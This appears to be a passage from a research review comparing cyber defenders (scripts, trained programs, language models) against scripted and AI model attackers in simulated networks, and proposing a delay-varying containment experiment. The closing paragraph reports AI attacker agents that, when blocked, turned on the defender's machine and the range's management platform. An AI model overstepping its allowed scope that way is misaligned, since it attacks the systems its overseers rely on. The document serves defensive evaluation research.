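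Singer and colleagues used Perry to run 55 combinations of attacker, defender and network. All the defenders and most of the attackers were scripted. Two of the networks imitate those of real victims. One is Equifax, the credit agency from which attackers stole about 143 million people's records in 2017, and the other is the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline.

Decoys alone mainly slowed the attackers. In the Equifax-style network, a mixture of decoy machines, credentials and data delayed an attacker that copied the original breach by 49%. The delay was only 2.5% for an attacker that already knew the network. In the pipeline network, a false network map slowed the well-informed attacker by 54.5% on average, and concentrating the decoys around the most critical machines slowed it about threefold. But almost every attacker still reached its goal within the 75-minute limit.

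Defenders that also restored machines after contact with a decoy stopped many of these attacks. The clearest figures come from a test that added finer monitoring, which let the defender notice more of the attacker's contacts with decoys. These are the average shares of the attacker's goals reached over three runs:

| Network | Attacker | No defender | Decoys | Decoys and finer monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
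| Equifax-style | Works through one path at a time | 100% | 86% | 3% |
| | Copies the DarkSide ransomware gang | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Pipeline | Works through one path at a time | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| | Copies DarkSide | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Office | Works through one path at a time | 66% | 66% | 6% |
| | Copies DarkSide | 66% | 66% | 0% |

Monitoring can't remove an attacker by itself, so the fall presumably came from the restores it triggered. Against the same defence, one attacker achieved 3% of its goals in the Equifax-style network and 60% in the pipeline network. A result from one range may therefore not hold in another, even with the same rule and attacker.

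Singer and colleagues also tested a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten times against each defence. It stole data in 2 of 10 undefended runs and in none of the 30 defended ones. If the defences had made no difference, both successes would have fallen in the undefended group about 6% of the time. The model spent roughly 90% of its commands on decoys under every defence. Since decoys alone reduced its success to zero, the test couldn't measure what restoring machines added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far weaker than current models. A model that succeeds in every undefended run would give a much more informative comparison.

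*BlueSTAR* compares fixed rules alone with the same rules plus a language model, also against preprogrammed attackers. In one attack, the rules alone lost all five target files, while the combined system saved them all. The rules had no trigger for the attack's only early sign, because normal network activity looks the same. In another attack, the rules kept closing the attacker's sessions but left its stolen credential working, so it came back each time. Acting sooner would have helped little in either case.

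### Trained defenders in CyberBattleSim and CAGE

Kunz and colleagues describe the random reimaging script that came with CyberBattleSim but give no results for it. They tested defenders trained by trial and error, which could reimage machines, block traffic and stop services. Each result is an average over 25 runs of up to 2,000 steps. Attackers that scored about 320 points on an undefended network scored between 99 and 138 against the trained defenders, a fall of 57% to 69%. Attackers earn points for progress through the network, so the scores don't translate into a success rate. A defender that acted at random took so much of the network offline that it broke its availability limit after about 140 steps.

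One of their results shows why an undefended baseline is essential. An attacker scored only 6 points against the defender it had trained with, but it also scored 6 with no defender at all. It had never learned to attack, because the defender had broken the availability limit so often during training that most rounds ended early. Without the baseline, the attacker's low score would have looked like the result of a nearly perfect defence.

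In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) replayed two leading entries from the second CAGE Challenge. Each trained defender played 9,000 simulated games, a third against an attacker that did nothing and the rest against attackers that followed fixed scripts.

Both defenders usually cleared an infected machine within one or two time steps, though a time step has no fixed length. The attackers were also unusually easy to hold off because they didn't learn from failure and tended to repeat an attack that had just failed.

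Restore left the machine clean at least 99% of the time. About two thirds of Restores went to machines where the attacker had only ordinary user access, and Remove would have worked there without Restore's one-point penalty. The winning defender used Remove constantly, but only about 0.4% of those orders went to a machine where it could have evicted the attacker. The number of defensive actions is therefore a poor measure of how much the attacker lost, so testers should log what each action removed.

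Decoys again accounted for much of the protection. They blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would have immediately given the attacker full control of a machine, though the attacker often got ordinary access instead.

### PocketAgents: a model investigates and fixed code acts

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested a partly scripted defender. When an alert fires, a language model investigates by reading a limited set of logs, then fills in a report. Fixed code checks that the report has the required format and requests a permitted action, then blocks the network address the report names. The model chooses whether to act and against which address, but it can't add new kinds of response.

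The attacker was Perry's preprogrammed copy of DarkSide on a small company network. Barbieri and colleagues planned 36 runs, but the companies hosting three of the six models rejected the requests, leaving 18. In 13 of these, the defender stopped the attacker from getting beyond the first machine or stealing any files. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

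| Model investigating | Attacks contained | Average time to block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 | 33 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 | 58 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 6 | 50 seconds |

Blocking took 26 to 76 seconds from the first prompt sent to the model, not counting the time before the alert.

Every block succeeded, and all five failures were runs with no block. In four of them, the model's final answer lacked the required report, and in the fifth, the model decided that it hadn't confirmed an attack. Because even the slowest block succeeded, the experiment can't show how long a defender can take before its block comes too late, or whether ten minutes would be too long.

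Barbieri and colleagues say that three runs of each configuration are too few for confidence intervals. They also ran no trials without an attack, so their tests didn't measure how often this defender would block harmless activity.

### Defenders run by language models

When a language model runs the whole defence, it also chooses when to act. *OpenSec* (2026) measured this in simulated incidents. GPT-5.2 took its first containment action at step 4.1 on average and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at step 10.6 and had a rate of 45%. The two models differ in much more than timing, so the comparison can't show whether waiting reduced false positives.

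The two largest comparisons of this kind share several authors and a commercial interest. Some authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the attack and defence software and one of the defending models, alias2-mini. Others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the more realistic networks. The comparisons do report serious failures by alias2-mini, which counts in their favour, but the headline figures need checking against the details.

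*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, with either the same model or alias2-mini defending. In one set of tests, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect hidden text strings from networks of 6 and 30 machines:

| | 6 machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| First string captured, no defender | 29 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Strings captured, no defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| Strings captured, one machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
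| Strings captured, every machine defended | 0 | 0 |

The paper describes both networks as going from 100% to 0%, but the attacker's undefended rate on the larger one was 67%.

The defenders finished their initial hardening within 3 to 15 minutes, before an attacker on an undefended network would have captured anything. The zeros are therefore mainly evidence for locking a network down early, and much weaker evidence about responding to an intruder who has already made progress. On the larger network, the defenders also made every server unreachable, which the test did not penalize.

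The other tests used two realistic networks, and the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. On the enterprise network, the attacker won even with Opus 4.6 defending. The attacker took 12 hours 9 minutes and gained control of 6 machines, compared with 4 hours 11 minutes and 11 machines in the better of its two undefended runs. With an eight-hour limit, the defended run would probably have counted as a successful defence. The lower number of machines is weaker evidence that the defender helped, because the attacker also took only 6 in the other undefended run, when some workstations crashed.

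With alias2-mini defending the same network, the attacker took 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes, almost the same result as with no defender. Alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 needed about two hours. The faster detection did not help, because alias2-mini left the important weaknesses in place and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. Ranking the two defenders by detection time alone would have put them in the wrong order.

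On the other network, which imitates a hospital organisation and a government agency, the attacker took no machines against either defender. With no defender it took 16, but over several sessions totalling about 48 hours, while the defended runs lasted 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes. Two of the undefended sessions, one of 4 hours 10 minutes and one of about ten hours, each ended with three machines taken. For runs of similar length, the defence therefore reduced the attacker's gains from about three machines to none. Part of that result was due to the network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which provided most of the protection when alias2-mini was defending.

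Each defended condition on these two networks ran only once. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) used the same networks for 20 more runs in June. In each run, Opus 4.6 attacked while imitating one of five known hacking groups, with one run for each combination of group, network and defending model. Each run lasted about six hours, including the defender's 30-minute head start. The study mainly tested whether AI attackers can pass for those groups, so it included no new undefended runs.

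The attacker won all ten runs on the enterprise network and none of the ten on the other. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network decided the outcome and that the choice of defender made no difference to it. The number of machines lost on the enterprise network suggests that the defender did matter:

| Group imitated | Machines lost, Opus 4.6 defending | Machines lost, alias2-mini defending |
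|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 |

Opus 4.6 lost fewer machines in all five pairs, averaging 4.6 compared with 9.8 for the other defender. If the two defenders were equally good, one chosen in advance would lose fewer machines in all five pairs only about 3% of the time. The success rate does not show this difference because it was 100% for both.

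The standard for success was also inconsistent. Balassone and colleagues count the loss of two machines as an attacker win in one enterprise run, but as a successful defence in one run on the other network, where the defender's session had already ended. Publishing the number of machines held at each hour would let readers apply one standard to both runs.

Detection took from 8 minutes to more than two hours, and in three runs the defender never detected the attacker. In one of those three, the attacker took control of the whole enterprise network within 84 minutes. Detection times varied with the model, the attacker and luck, so they can't replace a test in which the tester sets the delay.

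### Who or what set the response time

No published study seems to have varied only the time of containment or reset against a current language model. In the existing experiments, something other than the tester's choice usually fixed the timing:

| Study | Defender | What set the response time |
|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | Script | Speed of the monitoring and restore software |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Script, trained programs or people | A check for new alerts every 30 seconds, or the people themselves |
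| Kunz and colleagues, Claypoole and colleagues | Trained program | The program's choice at each step |
| Barbieri and colleagues | Model, then fixed code | Speed of the model's investigation |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Balassone and colleagues | Model | The model's own decisions |

*BlueSTAR* uses different attacker pauses, but each pause belongs to a different attack, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of the attacks' other differences. Hammar and Stadler's stopping experiments varied when the defender acted, but their attackers followed fixed lists of actions.

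### An experiment that varies only the delay

One model would attack the same range many times, and the tester would vary only the time between the first serious alert and the defender's response. The model version, instructions, starting point, budget, alert rule and defensive actions would stay the same. The undefended baseline should keep monitoring on, so the tester also knows when the alert fired in those runs.

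The delays should cover the range of undefended finishing times, with at least one delay much shorter than the fastest time. For GPT-6.2 Astra on a range like Zero Energy, delays of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 hours would be a reasonable start. Five delays between one minute and one hour would probably all produce similar results.

Nyberg and colleagues offer a good example of how to run these tests. Before every run, they restored the network from the same snapshot, let it settle for half an hour, and chose the defender at random. Random order matters here because a commercial model's speed can change over the weeks a large test takes.

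Precision is expensive. If half the runs succeed at some delay, the approximate 95% margin of error depends on the number of runs as follows. The costs use GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 on Zero Energy and cover the baseline as well as the five delays:

| Runs per condition | Margin of error | Total runs | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±28 points | 72 | $12,000 |
| 24 | ±20 points | 144 | $24,000 |
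| 43 | ±15 points | 258 | $43,000 |
| 96 | ±10 points | 576 | $97,000 |

Failed runs may cost more, because the agent can continue until it has used its whole budget. With ten copies of the range, 258 runs at the median length of 15.4 hours would take about 17 days. That seems affordable for a government institute or a large AI company, and 43 runs per condition would be much better than one.

Comparing success rates at two neighbouring delays takes more runs than estimating the rate at either one. A tester would need about 58 runs at each delay to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 25%. Fitting one smooth curve to the results from all the delays would reduce this number, provided the curve has roughly the right shape.

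Branching could reduce it further. A run with a ten-hour delay is the same as an undefended run until the defender acts. The tester could therefore save the range and the agent's working record at hour 10, then continue from that point twice, once with containment and once without. Both branches would share the first ten hours, so luck in those hours would affect them equally. Restoring everything faithfully is difficult because open connections may break and login tickets may expire while the range is paused. The branch without containment should therefore also go through the save and restore.

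#### Survival curves

A success rate at the end of the test hides when the successes happened. A survival curve shows the share of runs in which the attacker has not yet succeeded at each moment. The standard estimate, known as Kaplan–Meier, is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of runs that succeed at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still going just before it.

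Suppose the attacker succeeds after 4, 9 and 15 hours in three runs, and a fourth run crashes at hour 10. After hour 9 the curve stands at $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, or 50%. Leaving out the crashed run would lower it to 33%, even though the attacker had gone ten hours without succeeding in that run. GPT-6 Astra's unfinished twelfth run on Zero Energy is a real example. The method also avoids Perry's practice of recording a failed attack as if it had succeeded at the time limit.

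A run should continue after containment until the agent succeeds or reaches the same final time limit as every other run. If the tester stopped timing a run whenever the defender acted, the formula would treat contained agents as though they went on to succeed as often as the others, which would erase the effect being tested.

The curve for a five-hour delay should match the baseline until five hours after the alert, apart from random variation. If it differs earlier, the agent may have detected the defender, or the two sets of runs may have had different conditions. After containment, the curve should go flat. If it starts falling again three hours later, the response delayed some attackers by about three hours but didn't stop them. If it stays flat, the containment held until the test ended.

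The tester can also use the baseline runs alone to draw the curve that perfect containment would produce. The gap between that curve and the measured one shows how much the attacker recovers at each delay. The gap may well grow with the delay, because an agent that has had ten hours to spread could hold access that the script doesn't cover.

#### Whether the agent changes its behaviour

An agent may slow down after containment because it has lost access, or because it has noticed that somebody is defending the network. To separate these effects, the tester could save the range's state just after the first containment and start two agents from it. Both would have the same remaining access and the same notes about the network, except that only one agent's notes would mention the lost machines. If the two agents perform alike, the containment probably slowed the original agent only by removing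 access.

Useful measures include commands per hour, alerts per hour, the time to regain a machine, and how often the agent gives up. Alerts are especially important when the defender can act more than once. If an agent sets off half as many alerts after the first containment, the second response may come much later even though the rule's delay hasn't changed.

Blocked agents sometimes change targets. In early tests for *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, agents that could not make progress began attacking the defender's machine and the platform that ran the range, and the researchers had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions. A timing test should keep the range's management systems out of the agent's reach and report any attempt to attack them separately. Otherwise, a run in which the agent got back in through the test equipment would count as a failure of the defender's timing.
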